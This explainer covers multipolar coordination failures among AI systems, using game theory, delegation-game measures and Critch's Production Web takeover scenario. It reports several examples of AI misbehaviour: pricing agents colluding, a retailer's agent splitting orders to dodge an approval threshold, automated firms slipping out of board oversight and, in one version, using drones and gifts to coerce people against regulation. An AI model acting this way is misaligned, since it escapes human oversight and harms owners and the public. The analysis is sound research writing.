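# Multipolar coordination failures among AI systems: the arguments and the difficulty of testing them

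## Background: AI agents, their principals and the games between them

In writing on AI safety, a multipolar coordination failure is a bad outcome that several AI systems, or several of the companies that build them, bring about together although nearly all of them would have preferred to avoid it. No single faulty or hostile system explains it. Overfishing and arms races are familiar comparisons, since in both, each party acts sensibly given its own interests and all of them end up worse off. Some researchers hold that such failures could cause a catastrophe even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Others hold that most of the danger would disappear once developers knew how to make a single system do what its owner wants. Both groups use terms from AI research and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

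### Agents, principals and poles

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by running a purchasing budget or by writing and testing a program. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, though Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the boundary is blurred. The principal is the person, firm or state the agent acts for, just as a house seller is the principal of an estate agent.

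An agent is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. It can still misjudge a situation and fail. The definition covers only the principal's wishes, so if a firm wants to drive a rival out of business, its aligned agent will try to do that.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls alignment between a principal and its agent a "vertical" problem, and relations between several principals whose preferences all count a "horizontal" one. Fully solving the vertical problem would give an agent the same interests as its principal, but it would not bring the interests of different principals closer together.

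The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how many independent principals matter at the top. A unipolar world has one centre of AI-based power, and a multipolar world has several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unipolar case a singleton, which his *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. A world government or a machine could fit that definition. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the multipolar case only as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That broad definition includes a world that merely has a handful of rival AI companies.

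### Three kinds of setting

When the agents of different principals meet, the outcome depends on how far the interests behind them agree. In a common-interest setting, all parties rank the possible outcomes in the same way. Agents can have similar wishes without having a common interest. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents are rivals if both want a prize that only one can win, while two members of a team that wins or loses the prize together have a common interest. People rarely share interests so completely, but AI agents can, because one principal may send out several of them on a single job.

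Constant-sum settings are the opposite extreme. The payoffs always add up to the same total, so one party's gain is another's loss. Chess, go and two-player poker are examples. Mixed-motive settings lie between the two extremes. The parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when two firms negotiating a contract both want a deal but each wants better terms for itself.

A coordination failure cannot happen in a constant-sum setting, because no outcome is better for everyone than any other. Such settings are rare. Dafoe and colleagues draw on a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually removes pure conflict, because two of the three can gain by siding against the other.

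AI research has nevertheless paid much attention to constant-sum games. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, which gives only a rough measure, and found that about 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. A practical reason for this focus is that a two-player constant-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can perfect one agent without knowing which opponent it will face. Settings with common interests offer no such guarantee. For example, traffic can keep to the left or the right, but an agent that has learned to drive perfectly on the left is dangerous where everyone else drives on the right.

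### Two games

Two small games show how parties in a mixed-motive setting can reach an outcome that none of them wants. Each game has two parties, A and B, which could be agents, firms or AI developers. Each party chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to be careful (to test and check before acting) or to rush. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately:

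| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices in which each party's choice is the best reply to the other's, so that neither can gain by changing course alone. "Both rush" passes this test in both games. A party that switches to care while the other rushes falls from 1 to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 0 in the stag hunt. "Both careful" passes only in the stag hunt, where a party that breaks away to rush drops from 4 to 3. In the prisoner's dilemma the same move raises its payoff from 3 to 4,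 and the other party has the same temptation. The lopsided outcomes are not equilibria of either game, because the careful party would do better to rush as well. (If the parties may choose at random, the stag hunt has one further equilibrium, in which each is careful two times in three.)

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. In the stag hunt, the only such outcome is "both careful", which is better for both parties than any other outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma there are three: "both careful" and the two in which one party rushes alone. A lone rusher already has the highest payoff in the table, so any change would lower its payoff, even though the other party gets nothing. An outcome can therefore be on the frontier and still be unfair. In both games, "both rush" is stable but not on the frontier.

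The parties stay there for different reasons in the two games. Suppose A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Rushing is better by exactly 1 whatever A believes about B. In the stag hunt, care is worth 4*p* and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so care is better once *p* exceeds two thirds. The obstacle to care in the stag hunt is doubt about the other party, and moderate doubt is enough. That doubt can come from not knowing which game the other party is in. If A has the payoffs of the stag hunt but sees more than one chance in three that B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, A will rush. Two parties may therefore both rush even though both have stag hunt payoffs and would prefer mutual care.

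The remedies differ accordingly. Talk may be enough in a stag hunt. If A announces that it will be careful and B believes it, A has every reason to keep its word, and Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement "self-committing". With the payoffs above there is a snag, though: an A that means to rush would also like B to believe the announcement, because a lone rusher gets 3 and a rusher among rushers gets 2. A wary B will want more than words. (For the same reason the stag hunt counts as a mixed-motive setting, close as it comes to common interest.)

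In the prisoner's dilemma, talk alone changes nothing, so the parties need some way to bind themselves. If A can credibly commit to being careful if and only if B is, B can get only 3 by being careful or 1 by rushing. Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the parties play repeatedly with no known last round, and each is careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A party that rushes first gets 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, staying careful is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and rushing is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so neither party gains by rushing first when *d* is at least one third. This fails if the parties know which round is the last, because both will rush in that round, which removes the reason to be careful in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

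### How the idea developed

The eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence* brought multipolar scenarios to the attention of people who worry about advanced AI. In it, Bostrom asked how a society would fare if it had several competing superintelligent systems and machine workers were cheaper and more skilful than people in almost every job. Much of the chapter is about wages and unemployment.

In the same year the blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay that brought the worry to a wide readership and gave it a nickname, taken from the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, summarizes the essay as a set of multi-agent traps, all of them races to the bottom in the game-theoretic sense. Alexander wrote about the human condition in general, with AI as one part of its future, and the competitors he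 described were mostly people or institutions.

It also drew objections. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, found it too pessimistic because it seemed to assume that everyone is completely selfish, and suggested that 95 per cent selfishness would already change the picture. Whether so little kindness is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose each party in the prisoner's dilemma above adds a fraction of the other's payoff to its own. Being careful becomes the better choice only when that fraction exceeds one third. At one twentieth, a party with a careful partner still scores 4 by rushing and 3.15 by being careful. The objection is stronger where the temptation to rush is smaller, but nobody has shown how large the real temptations are.

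*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes the relation between people and AI as delegation, and classifies it by whether one or several human stakeholders delegate tasks to one or several AI systems. A "stakeholder" may be an institution, if it is united enough to act as one person would. Andrew Critch and David Krueger observed that most technical safety research had dealt with one stakeholder and one system, but they doubted that the world would stay so simple. They argued that once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. There are also financial reasons for the creators to sell copies and for rival laboratories to reproduce its abilities. Critch and Krueger called their prediction that there will be many stakeholders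 and many systems the multiplicity thesis. The thesis doesn't cover how well they will get along. Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of that, and recommended preparation rather than choosing between them.

Later in 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed "cooperative AI" as a research field. They grouped the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and the games above show why each might matter. Their paper largely proposes helpful things to build, and it takes the parties' preferences as given. By contrast, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes scenarios in which competition between automated companies ends in human extinction with no single agent to blame.

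The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, by Hammond and colleagues, is the broadest survey mentioned so far and is more sober in tone. It sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and takes its examples from real events and experiments where possible. Hammond and colleagues exclude the problem of aligning a single system because they don't count a risk as multi-agent if it arises in the same way with one system.

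### How common interacting agents are

When that report appeared, in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare", though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from the same month, added that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. Six months later, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an article from a research institute that tracks AI trends, listed several products that routinely ran groups of agents. Anthropic's Claude Research split a question among several copies of one model, and on the company's internal test it beat a single copy by 90.2 per cent while consuming 3.75 times as much text. Claude Code handed parts of a programming job to subordinate agents, whose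 edits to the same files could conflict. Epoch AI expected such arrangements to become nearly ubiquitous, and figures from 2025 probably understate their use in 2026. In these products, however, agents from one provider work for one user, so these are common-interest settings. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt arise between agents like those from different laboratories with competing interests, which Epoch AI considered a more distant and much less certain prospect.

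## What counts as a multipolar coordination failure

Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If thousands of people had one, each assistant would do what its user wanted, but every restaurant would look full, and most users would be worse off than if each assistant had booked a single table.

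A multipolar coordination failure can be workably defined as a bad outcome that meets three conditions, all of which this small case meets. The assistants are under separate control. An option that was better for all of their users, one booking each, was available. And fixing any single assistant would not prevent the bad outcome, because the restaurants would be as full as before. Researchers have no agreed definition, and each condition excludes cases that some of them would include.

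### Separate control

Two or more decision-makers are under separate control if no single person or body can redirect them all. Whether control is separate determines what sort of remedy is possible. A single owner who dislikes what its agents do together can rewrite their instructions, whereas separate owners have to reach an agreement and trust each other to keep it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, study how agents can fail in the opposite situation, where one organisation configures all of them. In one of their invented examples, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that keeps cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks everything "critical", and the cash agent demands the finance chief's approval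 for orders above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the firm loses its bulk discounts and its profit. This isn't a multipolar failure, even though it resembles a fight between two firms, because one firm wrote both targets and can change them.

Control comes in degrees. Two divisions of a large company may be more independent of each other than two small firms with the same parent.

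### A better course for all

For an outcome to count as a multipolar coordination failure, the parties must have had a feasible joint course of action that all the principals would have preferred. A course is feasible if the parties could have taken the actions it required, even if self-interest would have led them to deviate. If feasibility also required that self-interest keep them to it, the prisoner's dilemma would contain no failure, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there.

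A coordination failure must also fall short of an outcome the systems could actually have reached. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway, worth 6, or a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. They can't both have the motorway to themselves and score 6, so the best available average is 4, with one car on each road. But the motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3, which is 1 less than that average.

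On a single trip, that outcome is not a coordination failure, because the car sent to the beachfront would be worse off, getting 2 instead of 3. If the cars meet often and can take turns, it is a coordination failure, because each could average 4 and both would be better off. Whether an outcome counts therefore depends on which arrangements are open to the parties, which outsiders may find hard to establish.

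Hammond and colleagues use a broader category, conflict, which includes any mixed-motive outcome off the Pareto frontier, even if only one party would gain from a change. The definition here requires that every party would gain, because a party with nothing to gain has no reason to regret what happened. This requirement is too strict when there are very many parties. Someone, such as an arms dealer, usually profits from an arms race, but it would be odd to exclude the race from coordination failures for that reason. For large groups, "nearly all" is the sensible reading, although it makes the definition less precise.

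### An outcome that survives any single repair

A repair is a change that makes one agent more faithful to its principal, or better at getting what its principal wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent alone switched from rushing to taking care, the two would no longer both be rushing, but the switch would not count as a repair because it would come at that agent's principal's expense. When both rush, each agent is already serving its principal as well as it can, given what the other is doing.

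The condition distinguishes failures caused by interactions between components from failures of a single component. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, notes that several controllers can cause an accident through their effects on one another, though none of them is faulty. A system can therefore be unsafe even if each of its parts has passed inspection.

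Not every failure that involves several agents is a multipolar coordination failure. Suppose one agent invents a sales figure, a second builds a forecast on it, and a third places an order based on the forecast. Hammond and colleagues treat the spread of errors through a network as a multi-agent risk because it can't happen in a lone system. Yet correcting the first agent, or having the second check its inputs, would have prevented the loss, whereas changing only one agent can't resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

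People may disagree about which agent was at fault. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of agents, three annotators read records of failed runs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their independent judgments had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled their differences by discussion. But because their task was to find one responsible agent for each failure, their final agreement is weak evidence that each failure had a single responsible agent.

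### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal act incompatibly, as when driving models trained on different countries' rules fail to clear a path for an ambulance. The agents may have one owner or several. Two cars with different owners have nearly the same goal on a shared road, because a collision would harm both far more than risky overtaking could benefit either.

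Conflict, in the broad sense, covers mixed-motive settings in which cooperation is wanted but fails. It includes lawsuits and wars, as well as the depletion of a fishery by crews that never meet.

Collusion is the opposite problem, in which the agents cooperate successfully and this harms people outside the group. The two parties in the prisoner's dilemma could, for example, be firms whose agents set prices. Being "careful" would then mean keeping the price high, and "rushing" would mean undercutting the rival. A price war meets all three conditions from the firms' point of view, but their customers, who do not appear in the table, benefit from the lower prices.

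The three conditions alone would therefore class healthy competition as a failure. This is why the definition also requires a *bad* outcome, taking into account the effects on outsiders. Hammond and colleagues first ask whether cooperation is desirable, which is a judgment about markets or laws that game theory cannot supply. They warn that pricing systems may learn to collude even if their developers don't intend it. They also note that several proposed safety methods have AI systems check or attack one another, and so depend on the systems not cooperating. Some remedies for conflict could therefore do damage elsewhere, for example if a private channel that helps two agents avoid a fight also helps them fix a price.

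Progress in AI may affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. When goals conflict, greater ability may make outcomes worse, because the agents also become better at pursuing their conflicting interests.

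Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that a taxonomy of failures cannot show which rules of interaction are enough to produce a failure, or whether it appears only above a certain number of agents. They want researchers to produce such failures in controlled settings from explicit rules, changing one feature at a time, such as the order in which agents act or what each can see of the others.

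### Measuring the loss

The best-known measure of what separate decisions cost is the price of anarchy, which Sourbut and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. As a ratio it is

price of anarchy = best available total payoff ÷ total payoff in the worst equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the best total is 3 + 3 = 6 and the only equilibrium gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. It is 8/4 = 2 in the stag hunt, 8/6 (about 1.3) for the two cars on the motorway, and 1 in any constant-sum game with a positive total.

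The ratio uses the *worst* equilibrium, so the stag hunt scores 2 even if its players always manage to be careful together. It also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's incentives, but it lowers the ratio from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. Comparisons between games mean little unless the payoffs are in a common unit, such as money or lives. And because the ratio sums the payoffs, it can exceed 1 even when no alternative would have suited everyone, as on a single trip in the two cars.

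Nor does the price of anarchy separate a disloyal agent from a loyal one in a bad situation. For that, Sourbut and colleagues define a delegation game, in which each principal hands all its decisions to one agent. Every outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe what happens between them:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of 1 |
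|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its principal's | They are identical (0 means opposite) |
| Individual capability (IC) | An agent's result with the best and worst it could have got against the others' actual choices | It made the best reply |
| Collective alignment (CA) | The agents' preferences with those of the group as a whole | All agents want the same |
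| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' average payoff with the worst equilibrium and the best available outcome | They reached the best outcome |

The main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their best available average payoff and the one they get. If agents' and principals' payoffs are on the same scale, it reads

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *mᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + (*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀).

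The first term, the loss due to unfaithful agents, adds up each agent's shortfall in alignment, weighted by *mᵢ*, the strength of its principal's preferences. Here *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. The second term is the loss due to incompetence, where *w*₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium and *w*ₑ is the worst average possible given the size of the agents' errors. The last term is the loss due to poor cooperation, where *w*\* is the best available average. A separate result uses collective alignment to limit how far the best available outcome can fall short of the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite.

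When two faithful and competent agents both rush in the prisoner's dilemma, the first two terms are zero. The best average is 3, the equilibrium gives 1 and collective capability is 0, so the ceiling is (1 − 0)(3 − 1) = 2. Each principal loses 2, and all of that loss comes from the failure to cooperate.

The loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect faithfulness and competence, the loss in a game's only equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual care gives each side 99 and mutual rushing gives each 1, while a lone rusher gets 100 and its careful partner 0. Rushing gains an agent 1 point whatever the other does, so both rush, and each principal loses 98 points out of a possible range of 100. The proof shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. Sourbut and colleagues also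 generated random games, most of them small, and found that the principals did better on average as each of the four measures rose. In the example they present, with about ten outcomes per game, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games.

Faithful agents that cooperate perfectly will reach the principals' Pareto frontier, but the outcome may heavily favour one principal, because the agents may weigh the parties' interests differently than the principals would. The agents' capabilities are also hard to measure from outside. To know how well a group cooperates, an observer must compare what it achieved with what it could have achieved, and if the group always fails in the same way, the observer never sees the better outcome.

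### Five hard cases

Some cases sit close to the border. In the table, "yes" means that the case meets the condition.

| Case | Separate control | Better course for all | Survives any single repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner's team of agents botches a task | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Many copies of one model make the same error | Often | Yes | No |
| Two faithful agents deadlock | Yes | Yes | Yes, if neither has a fault |
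| One rogue system acts among obedient ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two developers both cut testing | Yes | If both would rather test | Yes |

**A team with one owner.** *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on failing teams. It covers 1,642 records of teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks in seven software frameworks. Six experts studied about 150 of the records and derived 14 failure modes. Faults in system design, such as repeated steps or ignored task requirements, made up about 44 per cent of the failures. Breakdowns between agents made up about 32 per cent, and poor checking of the result about 24 per cent. In one record, an agent that knew the required format of a username didn't tell its supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login repeatedly failed. A language model assigned most of the labels,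 though it agreed well with the human experts on a sample. The teams ran on models such as GPT-4o that are now several generations old.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, classes such breakdowns as "multi-agent coordination failures", and Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as a failure to work together by agents that share a goal. Both usages are reasonable, but experiments by Cemri and colleagues show why the definition should include separate control. In a simulated software company, giving the chief-executive agent the last word raised task success by 9.4 per cent, and adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 per cent. Many failures remained, but one designer could try both changes without anyone's permission, whereas no single designer controls the systems of rival firms.

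**Shared errors.** If three independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand cases, whereas three identical copies of a model with that miss rate may do so once in ten. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute, cites a study of over 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models.

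Errors shared by copies of the same model can do great harm to many owners at once. But no copy errs because of what the others do, and one developer can correct the shared model, so this is a shared fault rather than a coordination failure. The buyers' choices could still be a coordination failure if every firm picks the most accurate model on the market when all of them would be safer using a variety of models. Gradient Institute gives no figures on what buyers would gain or lose by diversifying.

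**Deadlock.** A seller's agent may accept any price above 90, and a buyer's agent may pay anything up to 110. The seller's agent holds out for 105 and the buyer's agent for 95 until the deadline passes, though both principals would have preferred any price between 90 and 110 to no sale. A designer could have ended this deadlock by making one agent give way. But if holding firm earns more on average, the change would lose that agent's principal money over many negotiations, so it doesn't count as a repair. If one agent had misread an offer, correcting the mistake would have been enough, and the case would not count as a multipolar coordination failure.

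If one system escapes its owner's control while all the others obey, that is not in itself a multipolar coordination failure, because repairing that system ends the harm. The same is true of two rogue systems with different owners, since each owner gains from repairing its own system whatever the other does. The other owners may still fail to coordinate, for example if they all see the danger but each leaves it to someone else to pay for a response.

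Suppose two developers each skip testing because they fear the other will, although both would rather test. An untested system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other, and a tested one has none. If both developers skip the tests, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one resumes testing, the chance is still 10 per cent, and only that developer is delayed. If 20 developers are skipping tests and one resumes testing, the risk falls only from 87.8 to 86.5 per cent.

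### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

Writers on AI policy long divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically, most clearly out of malice. Coordination failures fit neither category well. When a malicious user gets the outcome they wanted, no alternative would have been better for everyone involved. A typical accident, such as one caused by the misalignment of a single system, could have been prevented by fixing the system at fault.

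Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the two categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how a technology changes the incentives around it and how existing incentives shape the technology. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. Their criterion resembles the third condition above. They wrote that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same even if one agent behaved differently. This is somewhat stricter than the condition used here. A case in which twenty developers skip their tests would meet it, but a case with two developers would not, since a change by one of them nearly halves the risk.

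Structural risk is also broader in another way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include monopoly, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy. Some parties may profit greatly from these, so there need not be an alternative that everyone prefers. But one of their main examples could well be a coordination failure among states. If AI made it easier to track hidden missiles, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

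All these categories have vague boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this will be true of structural risks if they are defined as those in which structural causes are especially important. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that people do call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong. But two developers that both cut testing can be blameworthy and also be caught in a coordination failure.

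In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Later investigations, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was not a coordination failure under the definition above, since a working brake on that one car would have prevented it. But the pressure to switch the brake off came partly from competition, and repairing one car would not have removed that pressure.

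## How competition between automated firms could displace human control

Uber's engineers switched off one car's brake partly for fear of looking worse than competitors. In Andrew Critch's story of the Production Web, similar pressure acts on a whole economy. The story ends in human extinction, although in its main version no machine sets out to kill anyone.

### The Production Web as an argument

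In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that adopt it pull ahead of those that don't. Within a few years, robots and further software replace nearly all the workers at the leading companies, who leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. Taken apart, the story has five premises:

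1. Firms that hand more decisions to AI outcompete firms that do not, so nearly all firms automate.
2. Automated firms come to trade mainly with one another, because they close deals faster than people can, until together they need nothing from firms outside the group.
3. Regulators fall behind, or countries with looser rules undercut the stricter ones.
4. The objectives that the firms pursue in practice drift away from human welfare.
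5. By the time this is plain, stopping the firms costs too much.

These premises support only the conclusion that humans lose control. The argument for extinction needs one more assumption, that the firms' production uses up things that people need and machines don't. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

If the premises hold, the result fits the definition of a multipolar coordination failure. The firms are controlled separately, their owners would all have preferred a slower and more careful course, and any one firm that kept people in charge would fall behind without changing the outcome.

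Critch gives several reasons why governments might fail to step in. In the first version of the story, the firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors without a paper trail. Antitrust law offers little help where it judges firms by their effect on consumers, because consumers are getting more for less. In a later version, regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then do the same or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the system down, but the governments see no way to do it short of a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

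The argument depends most on the drift of the firms' objectives, because a fully automated economy that still did what its owners wanted would keep supplying them with food and air. Critch writes that the firms loosely aim at "maximizing production", while their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that earlier training tuned for productive business. This describes a drift but doesn't explain why competition would cause it.

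### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch argues more broadly that the details of the story hardly matter. He calls the Production Web a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route and the rest follow, but they can change places without changing the destination.

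In this example, persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Similarly, Critch thinks that changing the conditions under which all AI companies compete might achieve more than aligning or closing one of them, and might even be easier.

To show that the order of events is not essential, Critch tells the story four times:

| Version | What automates first | How people lose track |
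|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Digital currencies leave no paper trail |
| 1b | Software engineering, then management | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management, with some banks automating too | Regulators demand reports, but looser countries attract the firms |
| 1d | Bargaining, by organisations that run entirely on software | Everything happens in little more than a year, amid free houses and favourable news |

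All four versions end the same way. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which acts as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature. If managers keep their jobs for a while, firms gain by automating engineers, and the pressure on the managers remains. If banks are too slow, they automate or automated banks replace them.

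The retellings are weaker evidence than they may seem because one writer wrote all four, keeping the competition and the ending fixed while varying the rest. They show that the story doesn't rely on one particular sequence of events, but not that a real economy would return to its course after a disturbance, which would need a separate test. In the fast version, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons, and homeowners receive cars and yachts to discourage them from seeking regulation. This version also fits the thesis poorly, because a system that sends armed drones to a head of state is hostile in the ordinary sense.

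Critch applies the same idea to war in a story about automated retaliation. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. He endorses a proposal for firms to compete at supplying good regulation, and he admires the routines that keep high-reliability organisations safe whoever is on duty. He also sees a role for work on individual systems, with a strong preference in every agent against marginalising people complementing a reduction of competitive pressure to a "tolerable level". He concedes that someone still has to work out what level is tolerable in each industry.

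### Why a firm would stop serving its owners

In a long exchange in the comments beneath the story, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that competition would make firms automate, trade quickly and invest heavily. But he argued that a firm faithful to its shareholders would do the same, and its earnings would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them on whatever they valued, including their own survival. He said the main mystery of the story was why the shareholders end up with nothing. He pointed out that people already produce and save a great deal under competition, mostly as a means to things they want.

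Critch answered with a more detailed example, in which a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects it where its decisions depart from what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to go ahead without them, even if the system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies kept their meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

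This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with regular meetings as the careful option. It supplies the missing cause of the drift without requiring any system to deceive or disobey. Christiano was not satisfied, because he would call a system misaligned if it kept its owners content from day to day while moving away from what they really wanted. On that view, the story is mostly about a failure to align individual systems. Under either description, the strength of the drift depends on how much growth a company loses by holding the meetings. A board could easily accept losing one per cent of its growth, but probably not half.

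### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano thought the cost was very low. He illustrated this with saving, which stands for everything an owner reinvests instead of spending on human purposes. If the world on average saves 99 per cent of its income and one owner saves only 95 per cent, he wrote, that owner's share of the world falls by "about half" while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

He didn't state his assumptions. The simplest are that all income comes from capital, that everyone earns the same return, and that the one owner is too small to affect the average. Each owner's wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. The owner's share of the economy ends at

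10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of its original size. That is a loss of about a third, not a half. An owner would have to save as little as 91.5 per cent to lose half.

The correction strengthens Christiano's point. Owners who spend a modest part of their income on human ends fall behind very slowly, and they become enormously richer as they do so. But the sum measures only the cost of spending. The boards in Critch's example have a different problem, which is that human supervision makes the company itself grow more slowly. A lower return on capital can represent that cost:

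| Income saved | Return on capital, compared with the average | Part of the original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | The same | 69% |
| 95% | One tenth lower | 28% |
| 95% | Half | 0.8% |
| 50% | The same | 1% |

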